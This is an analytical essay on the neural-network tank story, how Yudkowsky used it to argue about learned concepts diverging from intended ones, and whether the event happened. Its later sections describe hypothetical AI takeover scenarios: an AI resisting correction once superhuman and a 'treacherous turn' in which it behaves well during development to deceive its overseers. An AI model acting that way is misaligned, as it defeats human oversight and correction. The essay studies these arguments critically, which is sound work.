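# The neural-network tank story as an argument about unintended learned concepts in existential-risk essays of the 2000s

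## The story and the essays that told it

The neural-network tank story is a piece of machine-learning folklore. Researchers train a program to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs, and it does well in their tests, but it later turns out to have learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, told the story in essays from 2006 to 2008 about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He used it to argue that an AI trained on examples may learn a different concept from the one its makers intended, and that if the AI is powerful enough, nobody may get the chance to correct the mistake.

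Yudkowsky acknowledged in print that he did not know whether the tank story was true. Parts of his argument may depend on its truth, while others may rest on mathematics, experiments or better documented failures. Telling them apart requires looking first at what he wrote and the proposal he was arguing against.

### The story in its 2008 form

*Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) set the story in the US Army, which wanted to use neural networks to detect camouflaged enemy tanks. The researchers had 200 photographs, 100 of tanks among trees and 100 of trees without tanks. They trained a network on 50 of each until it output "yes" for every tank photograph and "no" for every photograph without one. Then they ran it, without further training, on the other 100 photographs, and it classified every one correctly.

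The researchers handed the finished work to the Pentagon, which soon returned it, complaining that the network had done no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The photographs showed tanks on cloudy days and empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky gave no date or place for these events and did not name the researchers.

A neural network is a program made of many simple units and the connections between them. Each connection has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The network takes in the pixel values of a photograph and produces an answer. Nobody writes down what a tank looks like. In supervised learning, the method in the story, people supply examples with the right answers, and a training procedure repeatedly compares the network's output with each answer and adjusts the weights slightly to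 reduce the error. The labelled examples, here the first 100 photographs, form the training set. The intended concept is the category that people meant to convey with their labels, "contains a tank", and the learned rule is the criterion the trained network actually uses to sort pictures.

A perfect score on the training set proves very little about that rule. As Yudkowsky pointed out, the network might have stored 100 special cases (photo 1 yes, photo 2 no, and so on), which would give it no basis for classifying a new photograph. Researchers therefore keep back a held-out set, labelled examples that are not used in training and usually come from the same source as the training set. In the story, a network that had only memorised its training photographs would have to guess at random on the 100 held-out ones, and its chance of getting them all right would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 1 in 10³⁰.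 The researchers so had excellent grounds to believe that their network had found some regularity that ran through all 200 photographs, but they were wrong about which regularity it was.

The table compares how different learned rules would score at each stage if the Pentagon's photographs showed no link between tanks and weather.

| Learned rule | Training set | Held-out set | Pentagon's photographs |
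|---|---|---|---|
| Remember each training photo, guess at the rest | all correct | about half correct | about half correct |
| "Yes" if the day is cloudy | all correct | all correct | about half correct |
| "Yes" if there is a tank | all correct | all correct | all correct |

The researchers could see only the first two columns of results, and there the cloud rule and the tank rule have identical scores. Cloudiness is what machine-learning researchers now call a shortcut feature: it goes along with the right answer in the training set but is no part of the intended concept. The held-out set could not expose it, because the researchers had drawn that set from the same 200 photographs, with the same weather in them. Only pictures in which tanks and clouds come apart can separate the two rules. The Pentagon's pictures must have been of that kind, since a cloud detector scores at chance only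 when clouds are about as common with tanks as without them. (Had the Pentagon happened to photograph its tanks in sunshine and its empty woods under cloud, the network would have got every picture wrong.)

This is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which people train and test a system and the conditions in which they use it. In his August 2008 blog post *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky made the strong claim that past success carries no statistical guarantee of future success if the training problems and the real problems do not come from the same process.

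### The Singularity Institute and Friendly AI

When he wrote the essays, Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Palo Alto, California, a small organisation later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its main worry went back to an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good put forward in 1965. He expected that a sufficiently intelligent machine could improve its own intelligence, and that each improvement would help it find more, until it had far surpassed people. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk that such an explosion would end in catastrophe. The danger it described was machines' indifference to people, rather than hatred of them. People need scarce resources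 to stay alive, and a superintelligent system might have other uses for those resources.

The institute's answer was "Friendly AI". Yudkowsky had used the capitalised word "Friendly" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* in 2001 for an AI that is benevolent towards people. By 2010 he and his colleagues were describing Friendly AI as AI whose benevolent motivations remain reliably stable while it improves itself. They hoped to guarantee what a system is trying to do, since outcomes cannot be guaranteed. Nobody could have told by inspecting Deep Blue, the chess computer, that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might have shown that it searched for winning positions. This approach depends heavily on the system having the right aim to begin with. If the system learns its aim from examples, its builders are in the same position as the Army's researchers, who had good test results but were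 wrong about what they had built.

The chapter appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an essay collection that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited for Oxford University Press. Yudkowsky also wrote the book's chapter on errors of human judgement. In *Two draft papers*, a message offering drafts of both chapters for comment, Yudkowsky (2006) called the AI chapter "the new standard introductory material on Friendly AI" and asked people to redirect to it any links they had to *Creating Friendly AI*. The tank story was therefore part of the text he intended as newcomers' introduction to the subject.

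### Hibbard's proposal of 2001

The story appears in the chapter's section on technical failure, Yudkowsky's term for when an AI does not work the way its builders think it does, as opposed to when they build it to pursue the wrong aim. The section opens with a long quotation from Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The quotation comes from his article "Super-Intelligent Machines", published in 2001 in *Computer Graphics*, a periodical of the Association for Computing Machinery.

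Hibbard thought that laws constraining what machines may do, such as those Isaac Asimov invented for his fictional robots, were hopelessly ambiguous. He proposed instead to give machines emotions that would guide what they learn to do. Yudkowsky (2006) reproduced the whole passage describing this plan in a message to him. Engineers would first build relatively simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex and intelligent machines as innate emotional values, so that human happiness acts as a reward and human unhappiness as a penalty. These machines would also learn to predict the future, much as investors' programs learn to predict the prices of securities, and could then use their forecasts of human happiness as their values. Hibbard hoped that the machines' primary emotion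 would be unconditional love for all humans.

The plan starts with a happiness recogniser that learns from examples, as the Army's tank detector did. Hard-wiring then fixes whatever the recogniser has learned and uses it to control a far more capable machine. Yudkowsky asked whether such a recogniser would count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile, and whether a superintelligence with that recogniser built in would tile the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that a machine able to control a galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human face.

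The proposal was also less specific, and by 2006 less current, than the chapter might suggest. Hibbard's 2001 article uses the phrase "supervised learning", but in a message of 15 June 2006 he explained that he had meant learning in which outside trainers supply the rewards. He had left the algorithm open and had not had neural networks in mind. He had also revised the design in a 2004 paper. In the revised version, one learning process keeps updating how it recognises people and their happiness, and its reward is the agreement of the people it currently recognises. Another process learns how to behave, and its reward is those people's happiness. On 7 June 2006 Hibbard explicitly repudiated the hard-wired recognition in the 2001 design and asked Yudkowsky to quote the later paper. Yudkowsky kept the old passage and mentioned the new design in a footnote. He saw no relevant difference between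 the two and thought the older one was easier for an outsider to follow.

Yudkowsky chose Hibbard largely for practical reasons. The editors had asked him to quote specific people in favour of the positions he attacked. Most of the statements he knew of came from conversations or mailing lists, and he thought it unfair to hold an email to the standard of a paper. Hibbard's statement had appeared in what Yudkowsky described as a peer-reviewed journal. Yudkowsky would have liked to use AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, as a cleaner example of a similar problem, but introducing it would have taken far more space than the two paragraphs needed for the story about tanks and clouds.

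### Drafts, reprints and hedges

The story was already in the draft that Yudkowsky circulated on 4 June 2006 under the title "Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk". He sent it to SL4, a mailing list on superhuman intelligence and its consequences, and to several other lists. The next day Hibbard (2006) complained that section 6.2 followed his own words with a discussion of "neural network experiments by the US Army". Yudkowsky's answer of 6 June referred to "the particular neural network the army was using". Both men wrote as though the experiment had taken place. In the same answer, Yudkowsky gave his earliest statement of why he used the story, explaining that he had chosen it to make a general problem with supervised learning vivid, not to warn against one failed algorithm.

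A revised draft followed on 31 August 2006, according to the title page of the institute's Korean translation. It has the chapter's final title and a footnote to the story. Yudkowsky wrote in the footnote that the story, "though famous and oft-cited as fact, may be apocryphal", and that he had not been able to find a first-hand report. He referred readers to two tellings that also lacked references, a 2000 neural-network tutorial by Crochat and Franklin and a web page by Neil Fraser (1998), who had himself allowed that the story might be apocryphal. Yudkowsky added that failures of this type are nevertheless a major real-world consideration for people who build and test neural networks. He was separating this claim from the anecdote, so that it could still be true if the anecdote was false, but the footnote gives no reference for the claim either.

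Yudkowsky's web page for the chapter has a draft with a copyright date of 2007. The book came out in 2008, with the chapter on pages 308 to 345.

Yudkowsky told the story again in *Magical Categories* on 24 August 2008, with the same numbers and nearly identical wording. In the chapter, readers who skip footnotes can miss the doubt about whether the story is true, but the post includes it in the main text. Before telling the story, Yudkowsky says he has seen it in several versions and several places, sometimes as fact, and has never tracked down an original source. Afterwards he calls it a parable "which might or might not be fact".

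Much of the rest of the post came from the 2006 quarrel. In a message to SL4 on 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky had argued that a photograph contains no hidden tag marking it as a positive example, and had made up short lists of training examples to show that a molecular smiley face could count as either a positive or a negative example. *Magical Categories* reuses both passages, with frowns in place of the dogs in the lists.

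The chapter last appeared in 2012, when Yudkowsky published a version of it as *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* in the Springer volume *Singularity Hypotheses*, with the footnote on the story unchanged. Springer printed a comment alongside it by Colin Allen, a philosopher of cognitive science, who remembered hearing the tank story more than 25 years earlier and thought that repeating it "hardly enlightens". If the advice was not to rely on backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights, then in his view it was hardly news. Allen also called the story apocryphal. His main objection, which would apply even if the story were true, was that a tale of failure didn't help a person who hopes to program a Friendly AI work out where to begin.

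### One author's example

Many people told the tank story in the 2000s. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects dated versions of it, includes Yudkowsky's tellings from that decade alongside passages from a computer architecture textbook by Linda Null and Julie Lobur (2003), a work of cultural theory by N. Katherine Hayles (2006) and an introduction to statistics by Gordon Rugg (2007). These other writers used the story to explain neural networks or to reflect on how differently machines may categorize the world. Yudkowsky was essentially alone in using it as an argument about human extinction. It came up on SL4 in June 2006 because of his draft, and he extended it to the scale of the dispute by remarking that a network the size of a galaxy would have given exactly the same result.

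The 2010 summary paper from Yudkowsky's own institute makes the case for taking AI risk seriously in a few pages, without mentioning tanks. Yudkowsky, the first author, and six co-authors argue from competition for resources, the possible speed of an intelligence explosion and the complexity of human values, and they refer readers to the 2008 chapter for a general overview. They say they are interested in "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling". That remark was not about the tank story, but leaving the story out is consistent with it.

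Later writers on AI risk took the story from Yudkowsky's chapter. The post *Machine learning and unintended consequences* reproduces the chapter's telling word for word, as a parable about the danger of letting an advanced AI learn its goals from cases. The search behind *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* began when its author noticed that Yudkowsky had cited only a secondary source and set out to find a primary one for him. Such repetitions made the story familiar to people who worry about AI, but since they all go back to one chapter, they add no independent evidence that the event took place.

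## The argument, step by step

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and *Magical Categories*, read together with his June 2006 letters to Hibbard, contain six premises and a conclusion, though neither work sets out its reasoning as a numbered argument.

1. More than one rule fits the training set.
2. A held-out set gathered in the same way as the training set cannot separate rules that agree on everything that source supplies.
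3. Which of the fitting rules a system learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learning method prefer one fitting rule to another. It does not depend on what the designers meant.
4. A difference between the learned rule and the intended concept shows only under distribution shift.
5. An AI's own growth in power is a distribution shift.
6. By the time that shift happens, the AI may be able to resist correction.

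Conclusion: an AI that learns its values from examples can look right throughout its development and fail catastrophically later.

Premises 1 to 3 describe underdetermination, in which several rules fit the same examples equally well, so the examples alone do not determine which rule a system will learn. Premises 2 and 4 describe silent divergence, a mismatch between the learned rule and the intended concept that no test during development reveals. Underdetermination is far more common. It occurs whenever the examples do not include every possible input, and it is often harmless because the system learns either the intended rule or a wrong rule that an ordinary test exposes. Silent divergence also requires the system to learn a wrong rule and every test to share the gap in the data that made this possible.

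The tank story illustrates both. The network passes the held-out test, which rules out memorising, so the usual check cannot detect its fault. The Pentagon's test then provides the distribution shift. Without that test, the researchers would have had a detector with a perfect record and no reason to suspect it.

Premises 5 and 6 have no counterpart in the story. The network did not grow more powerful or resist when the Pentagon sent it back. Both premises are claims about powerful AI and need separate support.

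### One set of photographs, two designers

The case for premises 1 and 3 does not depend on the story. In his letter to Hibbard of 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky imagined a designer who wants a network to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. The designer uses exactly the same photographs and labels as the Army but a slightly different learning algorithm, and finds to his dismay that the network has learned to detect tanks.

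The point is clearest if the two designers also use the same algorithm. One wants a tank detector and labels every picture with a tank "yes". The other wants a cloud detector and labels every cloudy picture "yes", but these happen to be the same pictures, so the two files are identical. A learning procedure that receives only the file will therefore give both designers the same rule, leaving aside the random numbers with which many procedures start. For a picture of a tank in sunshine, the first designer wants "yes" and the second wants "no", so one of them has a detector that doesn't work.

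This argument holds even if nobody ever trained a network on pictures of tanks. The learner lacks information that it cannot get by processing the same data further. Yudkowsky therefore thought that more computing power would not help, which is why he had said that even a galaxy-sized network would fail. He concluded that designers have to put the missing information into the AI's starting state.

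That last claim goes beyond the argument. The example of the two designers shows that no network can satisfy both of them, but not which one will be disappointed. A much larger network, or one already trained on millions of other pictures, would have a different inductive bias and might well learn to detect tanks rather than clouds, but only experiments can show whether it would.

The labels carry only part of the designers' intentions. Yudkowsky compared them to a shadow that the intended concept casts on the data. A ball and a tin can held end-on cast the same round shadow, so nobody can tell from the shadow alone which object cast it.

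In the same letter, Yudkowsky distinguished telling two pictures apart from classifying them. Any program can tell a photograph of a tank from one of an empty forest just by checking whether the pixels are identical. To classify each picture as a "yes" or a "no", it needs a criterion that the pictures do not contain. Hibbard had written of a machine that would recognise people and their emotions as accurately as any human. Yudkowsky wanted him to say instead that it would classify in the same way humans do, because "accurately" suggests that the right answer is in the data.

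Yudkowsky regarded Hibbard's wording as a case of the mind projection fallacy, the probability theorist E. T. Jaynes's term for mistaking a state of one's mind for a property of an object. Yudkowsky (2006) illustrated the fallacy with the covers of old science-fiction magazines, on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist treated her attractiveness as a fact about her and never asked whether a giant insect would find her attractive.

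A machine might get the missing information by asking questions. *Inductive ambiguity*, a later page about the same problem, points out that a person looking at the labelled photographs might notice three candidate concepts (tanks, weather and brightness) and ask which one the designers meant, or make new pictures on which the three give different answers. A machine that asked only about borderline cases could easily go wrong. Suppose the tanks were photographed in sunshine, as in this page's version of the story, and the network has settled on brightness. It shows its user random patterns of pixels at middling light levels. The user, who doesn't know what the network is doing, answers "not a tank" every time, and the network concludes that only very bright pictures count. It based every question on the wrong rule. To ask a useful one, it would have to notice that several quite different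 concepts fit the examples. Designers can therefore work on underdetermination, and Yudkowsky called it solvable in *Magical Categories*, though he thought that no quick patch would do.

### The smiling-face example

*Magical Categories* applies this reasoning to Hibbard's happiness recogniser with two short lists. The first is the training set, with three smiles as positive examples and eight other items as negative ones. The second has eleven items that the AI meets after it has become a superintelligence, including nanofactories (imagined machines that build things on the scale of molecules) and two "molecular smileyfaces" (molecule-sized pictures of smiley faces). The table shows both lists and two ways of extending the labels from the first to the second.

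| Kind of item | First list (labels given) | Second list | Classification the designers want | Rival classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles | 3, all "yes" | 1 | yes | yes |
| Frowns | 4, all "no" | 2 | no | no |
| Cats | 2, both "no" | 2 | no | no |
| Boat and car | 1 of each, both "no" | none | | |
| Galaxies | none | 2 | no | no |
| Nanofactories | none | 2 | no | no |
| Molecular smiley faces | none | 2 | no | **yes** |

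Both classifications agree with every label in the first list. They differ only over the molecular smiley faces, which the first list doesn't include. A rule such as "a human face that is smiling" would produce the classification the designers want, and one such as "anything with the outline of a smile" would produce the other.

A negative example can only eliminate a rule that it contradicts. In the 2006 letter the negative examples were dogs, cats, boats and a car, so even the rule "contains a human face" would have fitted the data. In 2008 Yudkowsky replaced the dogs with frowns, which eliminate that rule. But adding more frowns and boats can't settle whether a smile has to belong to a person. The table shows only two of the possible classifications. There are 2¹¹, or 2,048, ways to sort eleven new items into "yes" and "no", and all of them are logically consistent with the first list,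 including those in which galaxies count as smiles.

The names in the lists make the designers' choice look more natural than it is, because the learner in the example gets the items without their names. A reader who sees "Molecular_Smileyface_1" knows at once what sort of thing it is and that nobody would want it.

Yudkowsky argued that the classification the AI adopts in such a case depends on how it generalises from examples, while the correct classification depends on what the designers want, which can change with the task. For example, a person sorting works of art might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, although she is only paint.

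An engineer could deal with smiley faces by adding some to the negative examples, and Hibbard pointed out that even simple networks can learn the difference. But Yudkowsky was worried about borderline cases that designers have not imagined and so cannot label. His examples included a very realistic tiny sculpture of a face and a tiny agent with its happiness counter set to an absurdly large number.

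Sometimes the designers do not yet know what the right label would be. Yudkowsky's example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a long legal dispute. An AI that learned the difference between living and dead people from labelled pictures of ancient Greeks could not learn from them whether switching off her life support would be murder, because the people who labelled the pictures would never have needed to consider a patient in her condition. This case is harder than the smiley faces, where the designers have a firm opinion but failed to put it into the data. With Schiavo, they would first have to form an opinion by moral argument, and they would still have to do so if they had more pictures of ancient Greeks.

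### Technical and philosophical failure

Hibbard's plan could go wrong even with a perfect recogniser. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky supposed that the AI's concept covers exactly those human expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so the plan seems to work. Once it has superhuman intelligence and its own nanotechnology, it can take people's faces, wire them into permanent smiles and make copies.

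The mistake here is in the choice of goal. Hibbard wanted people to be happy, and a smile is only a sign of happiness. Yudkowsky called building the wrong thing a philosophical failure, as opposed to a technical one. The wrong thing would help nobody even if its code worked as the builders expected.

Yudkowsky's main example of philosophical failure is a programmer who builds an AI to bring about communism. The first communists expected communism to give labourers shorter hours and more money, and to make people happier. They were wrong about the consequences, and Yudkowsky thought admirers of other political systems could be wrong in the same way. A programmer who writes communism into an AI has given it a means instead of an end. If the AI later discovers that the system makes people miserable, it has no way to reconsider, because the programmer never gave it the reasons for choosing communism.

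Under this division, the tank story is a clear technical failure. The Army wanted the right thing, a device that finds tanks, but its researchers were wrong about what they had made. A recogniser that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles would fail in the same way. The wired faces are closer to a philosophical failure, though one could also say the builders misjudged what their code would do. Yudkowsky called the two categories fuzzy and the border between them thin, and said one project could fail in both ways.

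The tank story therefore supports only part of the case against Hibbard. A better recogniser, trained on better pictures, would resolve the worry that the story illustrates, but not the separate worry that a powerful AI should not be pursuing smiles at all.

### Do What I Mean

Yudkowsky anticipates the objection "But surely the AI will know that's not what we meant?" He replies that the code is the AI, not something the AI is given to look over and hand back if it finds a mistake. If the code makes the AI pursue whatever a recogniser classifies as a smile, the AI will pursue that, unless some other part of the code makes it care about its programmers' intentions.

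Programmers have an old name for the missing part, DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean". Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes DWIM as a command on Symbolics Lisp machines, an early kind of computer. A user who had mistyped something could type "DWIM", and the machine would try to work out the intended command, succeeding surprisingly often. It could do this only because someone had written the DWIM command, and Yudkowsky argued that Hibbard's proposal contained no design for anything similar.

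Such a design could also go wrong if programmers defined "what I mean" as whatever leaves them most satisfied with the code, because a superintelligence might then rewrite their brains to make them as satisfied as possible. Yudkowsky claimed only that Do-What-I-Mean is a major technical challenge and does not come automatically with intelligence, not that this failure is inevitable.

The reply depends on a difference between beliefs and aims. The chapter is quite optimistic that an AI could overcome its maker's false beliefs. If Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of mechanical computers, had lived before Copernicus and built an intelligent machine, he would have believed that the Sun goes round the Earth, but the machine could have found out the truth if he had programmed it to draw inferences properly. An AI could likewise find out exactly what Hibbard had meant by happiness.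 But this knowledge would change its behaviour in the way Hibbard hoped only if its aim already referred to what he meant. Otherwise the AI might predict his disappointment perfectly well and still do nothing to prevent it.

The tank story doesn't help distinguish a machine that fails to understand what people want from one that understands and pursues something else, because the Army's network had only a rule for sorting pictures and no beliefs about anyone's intentions. Readers have since disagreed about which of these Yudkowsky was warning against. In a note he later added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay he wrote before *Magical Categories*, he denied that he had ever expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding human values. He said his concern was what people would have to get an AI to want. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* describes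 critics who read the early essays as warning about a failure to understand.

### Growth in power as a distribution shift

Premise 5 extends the argument from photographs to superintelligence, and the lack of a statistical guarantee is not enough to support it. *Context disaster*, a later reference page on the problem, concedes that this lack is often no cause for alarm. Nobody can prove that electrons before 1 January 2017 and electrons after it come from the same process, yet everyone rightly expects them to have the same mass. The premise therefore needs a particular reason to think that an AI's good behaviour will not last as the AI grows stronger.

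In Yudkowsky's chapter, the reason is that a stronger AI has more options. *Context disaster* puts this in half-mathematical terms. Let U be the score the AI's own aim gives an outcome, and let V be the value people would put on that outcome, with V = 0 if they never switch the AI on. The AI chooses the plan with the highest expected U among those it can carry out. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that during development it can either do nothing, for which U and V are both 0, or make a million people happy, for which both are 1,000,000. It makes the people happy, and its designers are pleased. Later it develops nanotechnology and can also fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. For this plan U is 10⁴⁰, while V is far below zero because nobody survives. The AI now chooses the smiley faces because it has more plans to choose from, although its aim and its way of choosing have not changed.

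A shift of this sort is worse than anything that could happen to the tank network. The network only sorted the pictures people gave it, and if the clouds in them led to errors, that was an accident of when someone took the pictures. An AI that acts on its learned rule searches for whatever satisfies the rule best, and this search leads it towards cases that fit the rule but not its designers' intention. If the rule is "make smiles", a thorough search will tend to find tiny molecular faces, because they are the most efficient way to make a great many.

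How much damage follows depends on how far the learned rule is from the intended one, and on how hard the AI pushes. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* notes that current image models classify pictures in somewhat non-human ways, since they can be fooled by specially altered images that would not fool a person. They may still be reliable enough for practical use, even on pictures unlike their training data, and the essay suggests that AIs with strange motives might be reliable in a similar sense. Disaster therefore does not follow simply from the learned rule being different. But the essay also calls it extremely dangerous to depend on such motives to keep AIs smarter than humans from seeking power over people.

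Colin Allen raised another difficulty in his comment on the 2012 reprint of Yudkowsky's chapter. Yudkowsky asks readers to "flash forward" to a time when the AI is superhumanly intelligent, and Allen complained that the chapter gives no clue how this happens. This matters for premise 5 because, if an AI's abilities grow slowly, its makers will meet the new conditions a few at a time. Each could then expose a fault while people can still fix it, as the Pentagon's test did. Yudkowsky did argue for sudden growth elsewhere in the chapter, by analogy with the first nuclear reactor. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, the process dies out, but at 1.0006 it keeps growing. The tank story has no bearing on whether AI development crosses such a threshold.

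### Correction after the shift

Yudkowsky's chapter defines development as the stage when the programmers are smarter and more cunning than the AI and can change its code without its consent. Premise 6 rests on this definition. An AI of superhuman intelligence would have left that stage behind. If its aims turned out to be wrong, it might resist correction, and it would probably succeed because it would be smarter than the people trying to correct it.

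The motive for resistance comes from an earlier passage, where Yudkowsky remarked that he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. He meant this as reassurance, since it suggests that an AI with good aims would want to keep them, but an AI with bad aims would have the same reason to keep its own.

In his letter to Hibbard of 6 June 2006, he gives a different explanation, in which the AI does not resist changes. While the AI is young, it cannot tile the galaxy with tiny faces, so nothing prompts people to teach it that these faces are not smiles. By the time it can, people's frantic frowns may still count against what it is doing, but the tiny faces outweigh them by number. Engineers might address the first problem by building an AI that accepts changes to its code, but that would not help with the second unless people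 also noticed the problem early enough to make the change.

Unlike the tank network, which deceived nobody, the AI might also have behaved well in development only to avoid being changed. A reader who commented on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that, if every smile counts equally, the few an AI gets by pleasing its programmers are negligible compared with the number it could manufacture later. Its strongest reason to behave well would then be to deceive them. *Context disaster* calls the later change of behaviour a "treacherous turn", and compares the AI to a confidence trickster who hands over five-dollar bills on Tuesday before a billion-dollar deal on Wednesday. An honest person would hand over the bills too, so the victim learns almost nothing from receiving them.

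The Army's network failed visibly and harmlessly. Its score fell to chance before it was in use, when it was only sorting photographs. One could even read the story as an argument for testing. John Danaher, an academic whose objection *Context disaster* discusses, suggested that developers could test an AI rigorously in a constrained environment before releasing it, which is roughly what the Pentagon did with the network. If premises 5 and 6 are true, however, developers could not reproduce the decisive conditions in such a test without first making the AI powerful. When that AI failed, its performance would not drop to chance as the network's did. It would still be very good at achieving its goal, and nobody could send it back.

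## Whether the event happened, and what a true story would have shown

Nobody has produced the photographs, the program or a report of the experiment in the tank story, so the only evidence for it is testimony. Judging that testimony means asking who told the story, how they could have known and whether their accounts agree. Gwern Branwen, the pseudonymous author of *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, did this with more than twenty tellings. He and several others looked for a first-hand source for over five years without finding one. When tellers gave a reference, it was usually to another recent retelling that led to no earlier source. Branwen concluded that the event probably never happened.

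### The versions and their differences

The earliest printed version in Branwen's collection is in "What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do" (1992), an article by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI research, and his brother Stuart. Some people remember hearing the story earlier, one on a master's course in 1990 and another in 1984, in a version about pigeons instead of neural networks.

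The table compares the Dreyfuses' version with seven others. Fraser (1998) wrote one of the two web pages that Yudkowsky cited. Hayles, the cultural theorist, and Rugg, the statistics author, retold the story in the 2000s. Royston Goodacre and two colleagues told it in a 1994 tutorial on using neural networks in chemistry, and a lecturer at Rice University told it to computer-science students in 2002. Blay Whitby included it in a 2012 beginner's guide to AI. Marvin Minsky, who founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told it in a 2011 Web of Stories interview, *Embarrassing mistakes in perceptron research*.

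| Teller | What the network had to tell apart | What it had learned | How the fault came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | Woods with half-hidden tanks, the same woods without | Sun and shadows | The researchers took more pictures in the same woods |
| Goodacre and colleagues, 1994 | Forest with camouflaged tanks, forest without | The weather | The network failed on a new set of pictures |
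| Fraser, 1998 | Trees with tanks behind them, trees without | The colour of the sky | The Pentagon commissioned new photographs |
| Rice lecture, 2002 | Friendly tanks, enemy tanks | Clear pictures or hazy ones | Unmanned tanks shot at nothing or at everything |
| Hayles, 2006 | Real tanks, plywood cut-outs | Clouds | The network failed on pictures with both in one landscape |
| Rugg, 2007 | NATO tanks, Warsaw Pact tanks | Sunny or gloomy days | The network guessed at random in front of the military |
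| Minsky, 2011 | Forest with camouflaged tanks, forest without | How dark the pictures were, because of how someone had developed the film | The researchers discovered it a few hours later |
| Whitby, 2012 | A firing range with tanks, the same range without | The angle of the shadows, morning or afternoon | The program answered "tank" when a dune hid the tank completely |

The Dreyfuses and Goodacre put the tanks in sunshine, while Fraser and Yudkowsky put them under cloud. Branwen found that almost every detail that could vary did, including the decade, the army and the number of photographs, and he compared the story to an urban legend. It is funny, has a moral and involves a respected institution, and most people seem to have heard it in a class or a conversation. As early as 1994, the computer scientist Fernando Pereira asked readers of RISKS, an online forum about computer failures,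 whether it had really happened or was only "urban folklore".

One of these disagreements, over whether the network passes a held-out test before it fails, matters directly to Yudkowsky's argument. The story illustrates his second premise, about the limits of held-out sets, only if the network passes, which makes the failure hard to catch. It passes in the versions by the Dreyfuses, Fraser and Rugg. In Goodacre's and Hayles's versions it fails on the first new pictures it gets, so the researchers never see a misleading test result. Minsky mentions no held-out pictures.

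Yudkowsky's version is closest to Fraser's, which already has the 200 photographs, half of them kept back for testing, and the Pentagon's own trial. The Dreyfuses give no numbers and do not mention the Pentagon.

### A question in Los Angeles

The nearest thing to a first-hand account is an email Yudkowsky received on 26 February 2013, which *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reproduces. The sender was Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist whose company had worked on computer vision in the early 1960s, partly for military customers. Fredkin wrote that the story "comes from me". He said that about half a century earlier, he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where a speaker showed how a "random net" could learn to detect tanks in a picture. At the end, Fredkin stood up and said that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day. He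 suggested that the network had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

Fredkin was describing his own suggestion, and the email does not mention anyone testing it. Branwen takes this as a sign that nobody ever confirmed it, since Fredkin was well connected in a small field and would probably have heard. If so, the story began as a good question about an experiment, which people later repeated as a finding.

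Branwen also suggests a candidate for the talk. In the early 1960s Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, of the Philco Corporation in Pennsylvania, were working on automatic recognition of tanks. Their 1964 paper, *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis*, described a two-level procedure for detecting complex targets in aerial photographs. The first level makes many small decisions about local areas of the picture, and the second combines them. According to Branwen, the paper resembles the story in several ways, including the number of images, but reports no failure. In 1991 Kanal recalled that the method had worked well enough that the Army agency funding it classified the final reports. He could not publish the results, and the money promised for the next stage went to a group working on optical filtering.

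Their way of preparing the photographs also makes Fredkin's explanation unlikely. It included a Laplacian, an operation that measures how far each point differs in brightness from the points around it. On a grid of pixels with brightness I, a common form is

L(x, y) = I(x+1, y) + I(x−1, y) + I(x, y+1) + I(x, y−1) − 4·I(x, y).

Brightening the whole picture by c adds 4c through the first four terms and subtracts 4c through the last, so L does not change. According to a 1962 report from the same project, which Branwen quotes, the operation eliminates the absolute scale of brightness. A recogniser that receives only L cannot detect whether the picture as a whole was bright or dim.

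That would rule out Fredkin's explanation for this system, but not every version of the story. Shadows cast in sunshine have edges, which a Laplacian preserves, so a recogniser could still have sorted the pictures by their shadows, as the network did in the Dreyfuses' version. Branwen thinks the photographs were taken under similar lighting, which would rule this out too, but he found the paper's description of its processing hard to follow.

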